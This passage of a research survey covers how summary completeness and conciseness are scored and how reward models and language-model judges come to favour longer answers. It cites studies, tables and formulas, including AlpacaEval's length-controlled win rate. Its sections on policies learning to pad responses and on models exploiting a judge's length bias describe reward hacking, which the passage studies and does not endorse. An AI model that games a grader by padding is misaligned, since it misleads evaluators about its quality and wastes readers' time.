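Such errors partly cancel out over many summaries. When Song and colleagues ranked 25 summarisation systems by their average scores, the rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.95 for completeness and 0.88 for conciseness. The method is therefore more reliable for comparing systems than for grading a single summary.

Newer models do the matching very well. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the matches made by DeepSeek-V3.2 with the majority verdicts of three graduate students. The model scored 0.958 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy that gives matches and non-matches equal weight. If a key-fact score is misleading now, the cause is more likely to be the list or the formula than the matching.

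### What systems score

The nine models in UniSumEval averaged 91.1 per cent for faithfulness, 76.2 per cent for conciseness and 50.4 per cent for completeness, according to the human annotators. GPT-4-turbo scored highest for conciseness (85.5 per cent) and completeness (66.3 per cent). The models did much worse on long documents than on short ones. On non-dialogue texts, average completeness fell from 67.0 to 31.7 per cent as texts got longer, and average conciseness fell from 86.4 to 67.7 per cent.

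Zhou and colleagues tested 28 models, the newest from November 2025, on 1,800 conversations that ranged from chats between friends to film scripts and business meetings. The models were told only to summarise each conversation and were given no target length. The table shows selected results in per cent, and its last row gives the scores of the human-written summaries that came with the conversations.

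| Summaries by | Completeness | Conciseness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 80.5 | 96.4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 73.0 | 84.8 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7 | 83.4 | 95.3 |
| GLM-4.6-Thinking | 61.7 | 85.8 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.1 | 75.8 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o | 59.6 | 76.1 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.6 | 70.1 | 93.4 |
| People | 39.1 | 65.4 | 81.6 |

GPT-5 had the highest completeness of all 28 models and GLM-4.6-Thinking had the highest conciseness, so choosing between them is like choosing between summaries A and B. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, beat DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, on both measures, by 11.6 points for completeness and 7.6 for conciseness, although it was slightly less faithful. Meetings were still difficult to summarize, even for GPT-5. Its summaries covered 80.7 per cent of the key facts, but more than a third of their sentences supported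 none of those facts.

Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, because each benchmark has its own texts and lists of key facts. GPT-4o's completeness is 59.6 per cent here but 50.0 per cent on the English texts of MSumBench, which Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*.

### Who decides what is key

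By these figures, people summarise conversations worse than GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model in the table. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many human-written summaries are too sparse to serve as a standard for models. That may be right, but completeness may also be low because some of the summaries are too short to include all the key facts. The human summaries of media interviews average fewer than 50 tokens, while the key facts for one interview average 265 tokens. A two-sentence summary can't include fifteen facts, and these summaries were 17.7 per cent complete. The human summaries of medical consultations average about 330 tokens, which is longer than their lists of key facts, and were 81.8 per cent complete.

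A list of key facts implies a length for the summary, even if nobody has stated one. Under a 48-token limit, like the one Stiennon and colleagues set for summaries of Reddit posts, even an excellent summary would miss most of a fifteen-item list.

About a third of the sentences in the human summaries supported no key fact, and length doesn't explain this as easily. The people who wrote the summaries probably considered different facts important from those Gemini 3 Pro selected. The model extracted the key facts and then reviewed its own selection. Four members of the team checked only the 4,759 facts it rejected on review, and restored 1,659 of them. No human checked the other 25,972 facts, which made up 94 per cent of the final list.

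Some of the results are debatable. One conversation is a radio report from a plane flying through Hurricane Gustav, and one of its eleven key facts is that the plane has four engines. A summary that leaves this out loses nine points of completeness, and a sentence that mentions only the engines counts towards conciseness.

One remedy is to decide beforehand what kinds of information matter in each field. Min and colleagues studied human-written summaries to find which kinds recur. Their categories for news include the main topic, the immediate impact and official statements, and those for medical papers include research findings, treatment and prevention. The researchers had GPT-4o propose key facts and dropped any outside the categories. For 150 documents, two specialists in language processing compared the resulting lists with lists made by UniSumEval's method, and preferred the new ones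 75 per cent of the time.

Categories still don't specify which reader the summary is for. Min and colleagues point out that one reader of a medical paper may want the treatment and another the figures on how a disease spreads. A sentence about treatment is padding for the second reader, but a grader can score it as padding only by using a different list of key facts.

Lee and colleagues mention a further limitation, that every key fact has the same weight. In one consultation that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, the list includes that the patient is eating well and that the cough has not improved, and omitting either lowers the score by the same amount. Weighting the key facts, as Gunjal and colleagues do with rubric criteria, would solve this problem, but somebody would have to choose the weights.

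*DUALVIEW* (2026) includes a prompt with the same definitions of completeness and conciseness, but it supplies only the source and the summary. The model has to report both scores to three decimal places without listing the facts it considered key.

### What happens when the unit is a sentence

Even with a perfect list, the conciseness score depends on how the writer divides the summary into sentences. Several edits to Summary A would leave its completeness at 0.90.

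| Edit to summary A | Sentences | Sentences with a key fact | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Cut the six unneeded sentences | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Join each unneeded sentence to a needed one | 9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Join eight of the needed sentences into four pairs | 11 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Add a repeat of each needed sentence | 24 | 18 | 0.75 |

Joining the unneeded sentences to needed ones with "and" removes no content, but it gives the same perfect score as cutting them. Joining needed sentences to each other lowers the score, even if it makes the summary tighter, because the six unneeded sentences then make up a larger share of the total. A model that learned to maximise this score could write long, padded sentences that each contain a key fact.

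In practice, models do write summaries with sentences that combine several facts. Zhou and colleagues show a clinical summary in which one sentence covers the patient's water intake, night-time urination, appetite and lack of fatigue. If any one of the four is a key fact, the whole sentence counts as concise.

Zhou and colleagues split every summary into atomic facts, each of which makes one claim, and get about 22 per summary. They use these facts to check faithfulness but still count sentences to score conciseness. Scoring conciseness by the share of atomic facts that match a key fact would stop writers from gaining or losing points by splitting or joining sentences.

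### Why repetition can count as concise

The last row of the table shows a different fault in the score. Summary A scores as more concise when it repeats every key fact it contains, because Song and colleagues ask the model to list all the sentences that support a key fact, and the repeat counts as well as the original. This follows from their definition of a concise summary as one that leaves out information other than the key facts. The score therefore measures irrelevance but misses redundancy and wordiness. A sentence that takes forty words to state one key fact scores as well as one that takes eight.

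Zhou and colleagues change the matching prompt so that the model returns only the sentence with the strongest evidence for each key fact. A repeated sentence then goes unmatched unless it also supports another fact. The doubled version of summary A would score 9/24, or 0.38, instead of 0.75. But if a key fact takes two sentences to explain, only one of them gets credit, and the other may count as padding.

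Human raters may look for a different fault when they grade conciseness. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instructs them to rate from 1 to 5 how well a summary avoids "unnecessary repetition and verbosity". A rater who followed these guidelines would mark down the doubled summary, but might give full marks to a brief summary without repetition even if it contained none of the key facts.

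## Why reward models learn to prefer longer responses

Reward models trained on human choices have often given longer responses higher scores, even though guidelines for human raters usually treat unnecessary words as a fault. This starts in the training data, where people tend to choose the longer of two responses, partly because it contains more of what they need. Length therefore helps predict their choices, and a reward model can use it as a shortcut.

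### Preferred responses tend to be longer

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three public datasets of paired responses:

- WebGPT has 19,600 examples of long answers to open-ended questions, and people chose the better answer in each pair.
- Stack has pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, of which the team used 100,000. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
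- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, all written by a language model. The preferred and rejected replies come from different prompts, one of which may ask for an unhelpful reply.

The preferred response was the longer one in 55.7 per cent of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6 per cent of the Stack pairs and 63.1 per cent of the RLCD pairs. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the imbalance is modest, but all three datasets favour longer responses.

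One likely reason is that raters care more about content than brevity. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters six criteria for comparing summaries, roughly in order of weight: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, conciseness and matching the post's style. Conciseness came fifth, so a summary that added a missing point could win even if it was wordier.

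Labellers can also prefer longer text for good reasons that have little to do with length. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of an article scored 6.23 on average, while the human-written reference summaries scored 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50 per cent longer, and the researchers estimated by regression that they would score only 5.68 if they were as short as the references, so length seems to explain most of the difference. But the researchers also read the 20 comparisons, out of 143, in which labellers had favoured the opening sentences by three points or more. Thirteen of the reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article.

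*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5,000 of labellers' choices between Reddit summaries. GPT-4 noted features of each summary, such as whether it served the same purpose as the post and how many of its facts strayed from the main subject. The researchers sorted the summaries into four groups by length, then used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how strongly each feature counts towards a summary being chosen.

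By these estimates, a summary from the longest group beats one from the shortest 71 per cent of the time, and a summary with no off-topic facts beats one with many 79 per cent of the time. Great length ranked eighth among the favoured features, behind purpose, clarity, style, fluency, coverage, focus and accuracy. Short summaries tended to cover little of the post, and the method credits every feature of the winning summary with the win, so it can't show whether labellers disliked the shortness or the missing content.

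### How length becomes a shortcut

A reward model can learn to favor longer responses even if the people rating them don't. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in which ratings depend only on content, but a hidden third factor makes good content and length occur together. The reward model is given each response's exact length and a noisy measure of its content. Fitting a standard regression to the ratings gives length a weight of about 0.53, so padding a response raises its reward without improving it.

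A short calculation shows where the weight comes from. Suppose that content and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and that the reward model sees content with a random error of variance s². If a rating is twice the content plus noise, as in the simulation, the regression gives length the weight

w = 2ρs² / (1 + s² − ρ²).

The weight is zero if length and content are unrelated (ρ = 0) or if the reward model measures content without error (s² = 0). When ρ is 0.5, an error variance of 1 gives a weight of 0.57, and an error variance of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.12. Real reward models are far more complex than this regression, but the calculation suggests that models that measure content more accurately should rely less on length, even when trained on the same data.

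Singhal and colleagues saw signs of this shortcut while training reward models. For each pair of responses in the data, they tracked how much higher the model scored the preferred response than the rejected one. The difference stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. Its confident predictions usually favoured the longer response, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter response was preferred.

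The reward models' scores were much more closely tied to length than the choices in the data were. People preferred the longer WebGPT answer only 55.7 per cent of the time, but when the team generated eight responses to each question, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. It was 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5 per cent of the choices correctly, which is consistent with it having learned little besides length.

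Balancing the data didn't always help. When Singhal and colleagues removed RLCD pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Collecting more of the same data may not help either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many different reward functions can explain the same choices, however many choices there are. Preference data alone may therefore not be enough to distinguish what people value from what merely accompanies it.

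### OpenAI's summarisation study

Stiennon and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, had already reported both a longer-winded policy and a biased reward model in 2020. People preferred the summaries of their largest feedback-trained policy to human-written ones about 70 per cent of the time, but the policy's summaries were also longer. To separate the two effects, the team fitted a logistic regression to the choices. In the notation used earlier, it amounts to

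P(a person prefers A's summary to B's) = σ( q(A) − q(B) + k × log(length of A's summary / length of B's summary) ).

Here q is the estimated quality of a policy's summaries, and k measures how much length affects the choice. The last term is zero when the two summaries are equally long. Setting it to zero lowered the policy's win rate by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65 per cent. Length also accounted for about a third of the gap between this policy and a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

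Most of the improvement therefore remained after the adjustment. The adjustment may even overcorrect, because a longer summary can include a point the reader needs, and controlling for length removes credit for that point as well as for padding.

Stiennon and colleagues found more direct evidence of bias in the reward model. They asked labellers to improve summaries by editing them, then had other people compare each edited summary with the original without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people and the larger reward model preferred the edited version.

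| Effect of the edit | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Made the summary longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Made the summary shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

The reward model did as well as people when an improvement added words, but ten percentage points worse when it removed them. The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for shortening edits, 76.4 and 62.6 per cent.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a grader's accuracy when the better answer is longer, minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. If we count each edit as an improvement, the reward model's length bias is 23 points and people's is 12. Some of the 12 points may arise because the shortening edits were less obvious improvements, so the difference between the two figures better indicates how much bias the reward model added.

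The reward model also sometimes favoured plain repetition. Stiennon and colleagues had it compare a post's title with the same title repeated twice. The larger, 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave the repeated title the higher score about 42 per cent of the time. A 1.3-billion-parameter model did so only 15 per cent of the time, so a larger reward model doesn't always make fewer errors of this kind.

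### What a policy learns from such a reward

Singhal and colleagues used their reward models to train policies based on Llama-7B, a small open model. The policies' average response length rose on every dataset, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

To measure how much of the increase in reward came from length, the team grouped responses by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward before and after training within each group, where length hardly varies. Dividing the gain within groups by the total gain gives the share that length doesn't explain. This share was 2.0 per cent on WebGPT, 53.4 per cent on Stack and 27.2 per cent on RLCD.

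The WebGPT figure is less certain than it looks because training lengthened the answers so much that few from before and after fell into the same length group. When Singhal and colleagues used a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, the answers stayed shorter and the share was 15.1 per cent. The share on Stack may be high because the original responses were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow.

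The team then replaced the learned reward with one that ignored content entirely:

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |

This reward is highest when a response is exactly L tokens long, with L set to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A set of prompted language models then compared the trained policies' responses with the original model's. As a further check, Singhal and colleagues had the original model write eight responses to each prompt and submitted the longest one for comparison.

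| Win rate against the original model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Policy trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight original responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

By this test, training on a learned reward worked barely better than training on a token count. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the policy trained on length won 56 per cent of the time with an average of 118 tokens, while the longest of eight responses won 48 per cent with an average of 141.

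Singhal and colleagues suggest that the length-only policy did well because it was penalized for departing from the original model. Repetitive filler would be very unlike the original model's writing, so the policy had to reach the target length by describing things more fully. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD, though it barely changed on Stack. Some of the added length was therefore probably useful detail. The result still reflects poorly on the learned rewards, which should have been able to distinguish useful detail from filler.

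### The link depends on the data

Length predicts preference more strongly in some datasets than in others. Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness ratings was 0.26 in HelpSteer and 0.06 in HelpSteer2. A straight-line relationship between the two ratings would therefore explain 6.5 per cent of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer and 0.4 per cent in HelpSteer2. The correlation between helpfulness and the number of characters was also lower in HelpSteer2, at 0.08 compared with 0.20 in HelpSteer.

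Wang and colleagues take this to mean that verbosity influenced the annotators less, and they expect reward models trained on the new data to learn that verbose responses aren't much more helpful. For the new data, several people instead of one rated each response, and each annotator rated two responses to the same prompt in succession, which made it easier to keep the scores consistent.

But the responses had changed too. A single model with 43 billion parameters wrote the responses in HelpSteer, while several generations of models and some human writers produced those in HelpSteer2. The average length tripled, from 497 to 1,493 characters. Extra detail is more likely to help a response of about 80 words than one of about 250, so the correlation might have fallen even if the annotators had behaved as before.

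A correlation close to zero can also result from effects that cancel out. Readers might welcome more detail in answers to some prompts and dislike it in others. Whatever caused the change, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 benefits less from treating length as a sign of quality.

### Separating length from information

These correlations do not show that a grader rewards length itself. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem, which applies to any attribute of a response. Subtracting the average reward of short responses from that of long ones does not isolate the effect of length, because the long responses may also be more complete or better formatted. The difference includes the effect of everything that tends to accompany length, so a reward model that ignored length could still appear to favour it.

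What we want to know is how the reward changes when a response becomes longer and nothing else about it changes:

effect of length = average of [ r(x, long version) − r(x, short version) ]

Usually a response exists in only one version, long or short, so Reber and colleagues have a language model write the other. The model often makes unwanted changes as well, such as correcting spelling mistakes, so they have it rewrite each response twice. A long response becomes short and then long again, and they compare the two rewritten versions, both of which have correct spelling. The unwanted changes cancel out on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewriting and their effect on the reward is separate from that of length.

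Length is difficult to test with this method because the rewriting model may fill the extra space with useful facts, and the comparison then measures the value of those facts as well. A test for length bias therefore has to keep the information the same. For the question about atmospheric gases, we could compare "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon" with a rambling sentence that names the same three gases and gives no other information. A grader that regularly scores the rambling sentence higher is rewarding length.

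The opposite comparison holds length constant and changes the information. One answer could name all three gases, and another of equal length could name two of them and repeat one. A grader that scores the complete answer higher is responding to the information, since the lengths are equal. Together, the two comparisons show how much length and information each affect the grader's scores.

Some benchmarks use existing pairs of responses instead of rewriting them. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes one built from the public Arena Human Preference 140K dataset to study cases in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response. The paper also distinguishes a preference for length regardless of quality from a preference for unnecessary detail or repetition. Pairs in which the longer response lost can show whether a reward model resists favoring length, but a model that always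 chose the shorter response would get them all right, so a fair test also needs pairs in which the longer response deserved to win.

### Length bias in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and one older one. Three of the recent models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, and one of these led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The older model, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, is based on the language model DeBERTa.

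The team used school mathematics problems because a correct solution can be short or long. For each problem, they had a small Llama model produce a correct solution and an incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then told the same model to rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length while keeping the answer, and these rewrites averaged 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or padded.

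The table shows how often each reward model did so.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Padded correct solution preferred | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

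DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of about the same length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded, probably because of the added length. Padding the incorrect solution instead would have been a useful check, since a model that rewards only length should choose that solution just as readily.

The four newer models have the opposite fault. They fairly often scored a padded correct solution below a short wrong one, and the AllenAI model did so in almost 44 per cent of cases. It is reasonable to score a padded solution below a concise one, because padding wastes the reader's time, but not below a wrong one. The models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

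Some of that drop may have occurred because the small model that wrote the padded solutions introduced mistakes or clumsy explanations that deserved a lower score. But this would affect all five reward models, so it can't by itself explain why the drop was more than three times as large for one Llama-based model as for the other.

The newer models penalised padding in the mathematics test, but reward and length were positively correlated for all five models across the responses in RewardBench 2, which cover many kinds of request. The rank correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Taken alone, these figures might suggest that the newer models still favour long responses.

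The correlation between length and reward comes partly from comparing responses to different prompts. A request for an essay calls for a longer response than a request for a date, and rewards may differ between the two for many reasons. Fein and colleagues also generated 64 responses to each of 512 open-ended prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The average size of the correlation across the five reward models was 0.32 when they pooled all the responses, but 0.10 when they compared only responses to the same prompt. For the four newer models, the same-prompt correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.13.

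The comparison within prompts matters more for training, because the policy has to learn which response to a given prompt gets the highest reward. It also suggests progress since 2023, when Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and reward among responses to the same prompt. The 2023 study used different prompts and different models to write the responses, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

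Even if length correlates only weakly with reward in a test, it may still come to matter during training. Lamparth and colleagues stress that developers usually check a reward model on a fixed set of responses, while a policy in training produces new ones and shifts towards whatever scores well. If a kind of padding that is rare in the test set gets a high reward, the policy can learn to use it all the time.

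## When language-model judges favour longer answers

Language-model judges, like reward models, can favour longer answers. Some evaluators use models trained for judging, but many prompt a general-purpose model and usually can't inspect its training data to find out why it favours length. They can test the judge instead, but some tests are much better than others at separating the effect of length from that of the useful content that often comes with it.

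### Relating verdicts to length

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 favours longer answers to the same prompt. They had a small model write 100 responses to each of three creative prompts, including one for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of these responses in both orders, and the team recorded a draw unless the two verdicts agreed. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer response, and almost always did so when the difference in length was large. The strength of this tendency varied between prompts.

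Saito and colleagues note that this doesn't establish a bias, because the longer blog posts may simply have been better. They therefore turned to a public dataset, HH-RLHF, in which people had already chosen the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, and calculated

bias = P(judge disagrees | people chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | people chose the longer).

This is the same accuracy gap used earlier to compare OpenAI's reward model with people. It was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for the older GPT-3.5. Both judges often chose the longer conversation even when people had preferred the shorter one.

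However, an unbiased judge may not score zero on this measure. Suppose the longer response is better in 60 per cent of pairs, and one human label in five is wrong. A perfect judge would then agree with 86 per cent of the labels that favour the longer response but only 73 per cent of those that favour the shorter one, giving it a bias score of 0.13. GPT-4's score is well above that, so label errors on this scale wouldn't explain all of it.

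People like longer responses too, so a judge can favour length and still match human preferences. In *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and human annotators both compared 21,690 pairs of answers from 30 models to questions in ten Indian languages. Both slightly favoured the longer answer, people a little more than GPT-4. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60 per cent of the time. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, perhaps because the longest answers in these languages contained gibberish.

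This does not necessarily contradict Saito and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 favoured length more than people did, because the two studies measure different things. Watts and colleagues compare how often graders choose the longer answer overall, and two graders can each choose it 60 per cent of the time but in different pairs. Saito and colleagues look at the pairs in which people chose the shorter response, where a bias towards length would do the most harm.

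### Padding a response, and cutting one

A more direct test changes the length of a response and tries to keep everything else the same. In an early version described by Saito and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues padded answers that were lists, such as examples of round fruit, by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded list more than 90 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10 per cent of the time. But repetition in a list is easy to spot, so GPT-4's good result may not extend to subtler padding.

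Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on subtler padding and also on missing content. The tests ran between April and June 2025, so newer models have since replaced these judges. There were two sets of pairs:

- In 50 padded pairs, one response was an expansion of the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both, and its instructions for the expansion were to add detail and elaboration but no new facts. The originals averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. The questions covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions.
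- In 25 truncated pairs, one response was a full answer averaging 485 words. The other was the same answer cut at a sentence boundary to about 40 per cent of its length.

For the padded pairs, Soumik calculated

bias = P(judge prefers the longer) − P(judge prefers the shorter).

The judge could also declare a tie, which Soumik treats as the correct verdict. The score is +1 if the judge always chose the longer response and −1 if it always chose the shorter one. For the truncated pairs, the score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the full answer.

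| Judge | Bias on padded pairs | Full answer preferred on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Three of the five judges favoured the longer response, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. Across the 50 pairs, Llama chose the longer response 22 more times than the shorter one, which is very unlikely to be chance. Claude chose the shorter response only six more times than the longer one, so its preference for concision may not be real, but it showed no sign of favouring length.

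A low score on the padded pairs could come from a judge that detects padding or from one that prefers short responses whatever they leave out. The truncated pairs distinguish between the two. GPT-4o and Claude almost always preferred the full answer when the short one was missing content, which rules out the second explanation.

The truncated pairs are much less informative about the other three judges. The full answer was always the longer one, so a judge that only counted words would score 100 per cent. The data therefore can't support Soumik's conclusion that these three favour length regardless of content. A stricter test would compare a short, complete response with a long, incomplete one. For the question about atmospheric gases, it could pair "Nitrogen, oxygen and argon" with a paragraph that names only two of the three. Fein and colleagues ran this type of test on reward models, comparing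 padded correct solutions with shorter wrong ones.

The padded pairs also have weaknesses. In 16 of the 50, the expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in those cases a vote for the longer response was a vote for the original. Elaboration can also help a reader, especially when the original answer to a mathematics question is only 64 words long. Soumik didn't ask people which version they preferred, so some of the judges' apparent bias may be good judgment. But if the added text is useless, a judge should prefer the shorter response, and even GPT-4o's neutral score would be too lenient.

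Soumik also tried a prompt that required step-by-step reasoning, but it didn't remove the preference for length. In another test, Soumik used a combined prompt that added a five-part rubric, and ran each comparison in both orders.

| Judge | Simple prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
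| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Under the combined prompt, all five judges favoured the longer response. The same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human choices on another benchmark, MT-Bench, from 58.0 to 69.5 per cent, so an evaluator who checked only agreement would have adopted it without noticing the shift towards longer responses. The rubric may be partly responsible, since it gives points for completeness and depth of reasoning but none for brevity. It can't be the only cause, because reasoning alone moved GPT-4o's score by 0.30.

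A judge's preference for length also depends on the type of task and the form of grading. Saito and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when it rated them for faithfulness and coverage. That preference was strong when GPT-4 graded summaries one at a time, but not when it compared two. An evaluator therefore has to test each judge with the prompt and on the type of task it will be used for.

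### When a biased judge still ranks models correctly

Researchers can test a judge for length bias without writing padded responses by using pairs of responses that people rated as ties. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) converted text conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, into synthetic speech. They then selected the tied pairs in which one response was at least five tokens longer. Every audio model they tested as a judge preferred the longer response significantly more often than the shorter one.

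The people read these responses while the judges heard them, so the two groups weren't grading quite the same thing. A tie can also mean that one response was more complete and the other more concise. Still, in ties, a judge with no preference for length should choose the longer and shorter responses about equally often, unless it consistently gives more weight to completeness than people do.

Despite this bias, one of the judges, GPT-4o-Audio, ranked the models much as humans did, with a correlation of more than 0.9. Manakul and colleagues say this is partly because the bias mostly affected pairs of similar quality, and ties made up only about 20 per cent of the data. The bias also didn't favour particular models, so the errors largely cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel out on a leaderboard where some models habitually write more than others.

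### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the win rate was easy to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard responses was 64.3 per cent when it was told to answer with as much detail as possible, and 22.9 per cent when it was told to be concise but still give all the necessary information.

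AlpacaEval did not originally correct for length, because people showed a similar bias towards longer answers in the data its creators studied. This became a serious problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because developers could then raise a model's rank by making it write more.

Dubois and colleagues ask what the win rate would be if the tested model's responses were as long as the baseline's. Their first step is to describe the judge's choices with a logistic regression. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x,

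P(judge prefers m's response) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh( (Lₘ − L_b) / s ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ).

The function σ is the same one that turns a difference in scores into a probability in the Bradley-Terry formula. Inside it are three terms:

- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b is how much better the tested model is than the baseline overall.
- **Length:** Lₘ and L_b are the lengths of the two responses, and s is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each extra word counts for less as the gap grows. The number φ measures how strongly length affects this model's results.
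- **Instruction:** γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b adjusts for how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

The second step is to fit these numbers to the judge's recorded preferences. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties γₓ once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fit the other terms for each model separately, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones.

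The third step is to set Lₘ equal to L_b. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, and the average of the predictions that remain is the new score:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ).

Suppose a model is slightly worse than the baseline, with θₘ − θ_b = −0.4, but its responses are always one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.8. If we ignore the instruction term, the length term adds 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the judge prefers the model σ(0.21) = 55 per cent of the time. Without the length term, the judge would prefer it σ(−0.4) = 40 per cent of the time.

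Stiennon and colleagues used the same approach when they adjusted human choices between summaries. The AlpacaEval version also keeps two useful properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50 per cent, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30 into 70. Dividing a win rate by length would usually remove both properties.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo now scored 41.9 per cent with the concise prompt and 51.6 per cent with the detailed one, a gap of about 10 points instead of 41. The correction also changed the March 2024 leaderboard.

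| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | down 8 |

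Before the correction for length, two entries based on open models fine-tuned on preference data ranked above Claude 3 Opus. Afterwards they were about ten points below it. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers, though it doesn't show that anyone did so deliberately.

The new ranking was also closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With so few models, the improvement is just short of statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena's voters may also favour longer answers, so its ranking isn't a neutral standard.

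### Style control on public leaderboards

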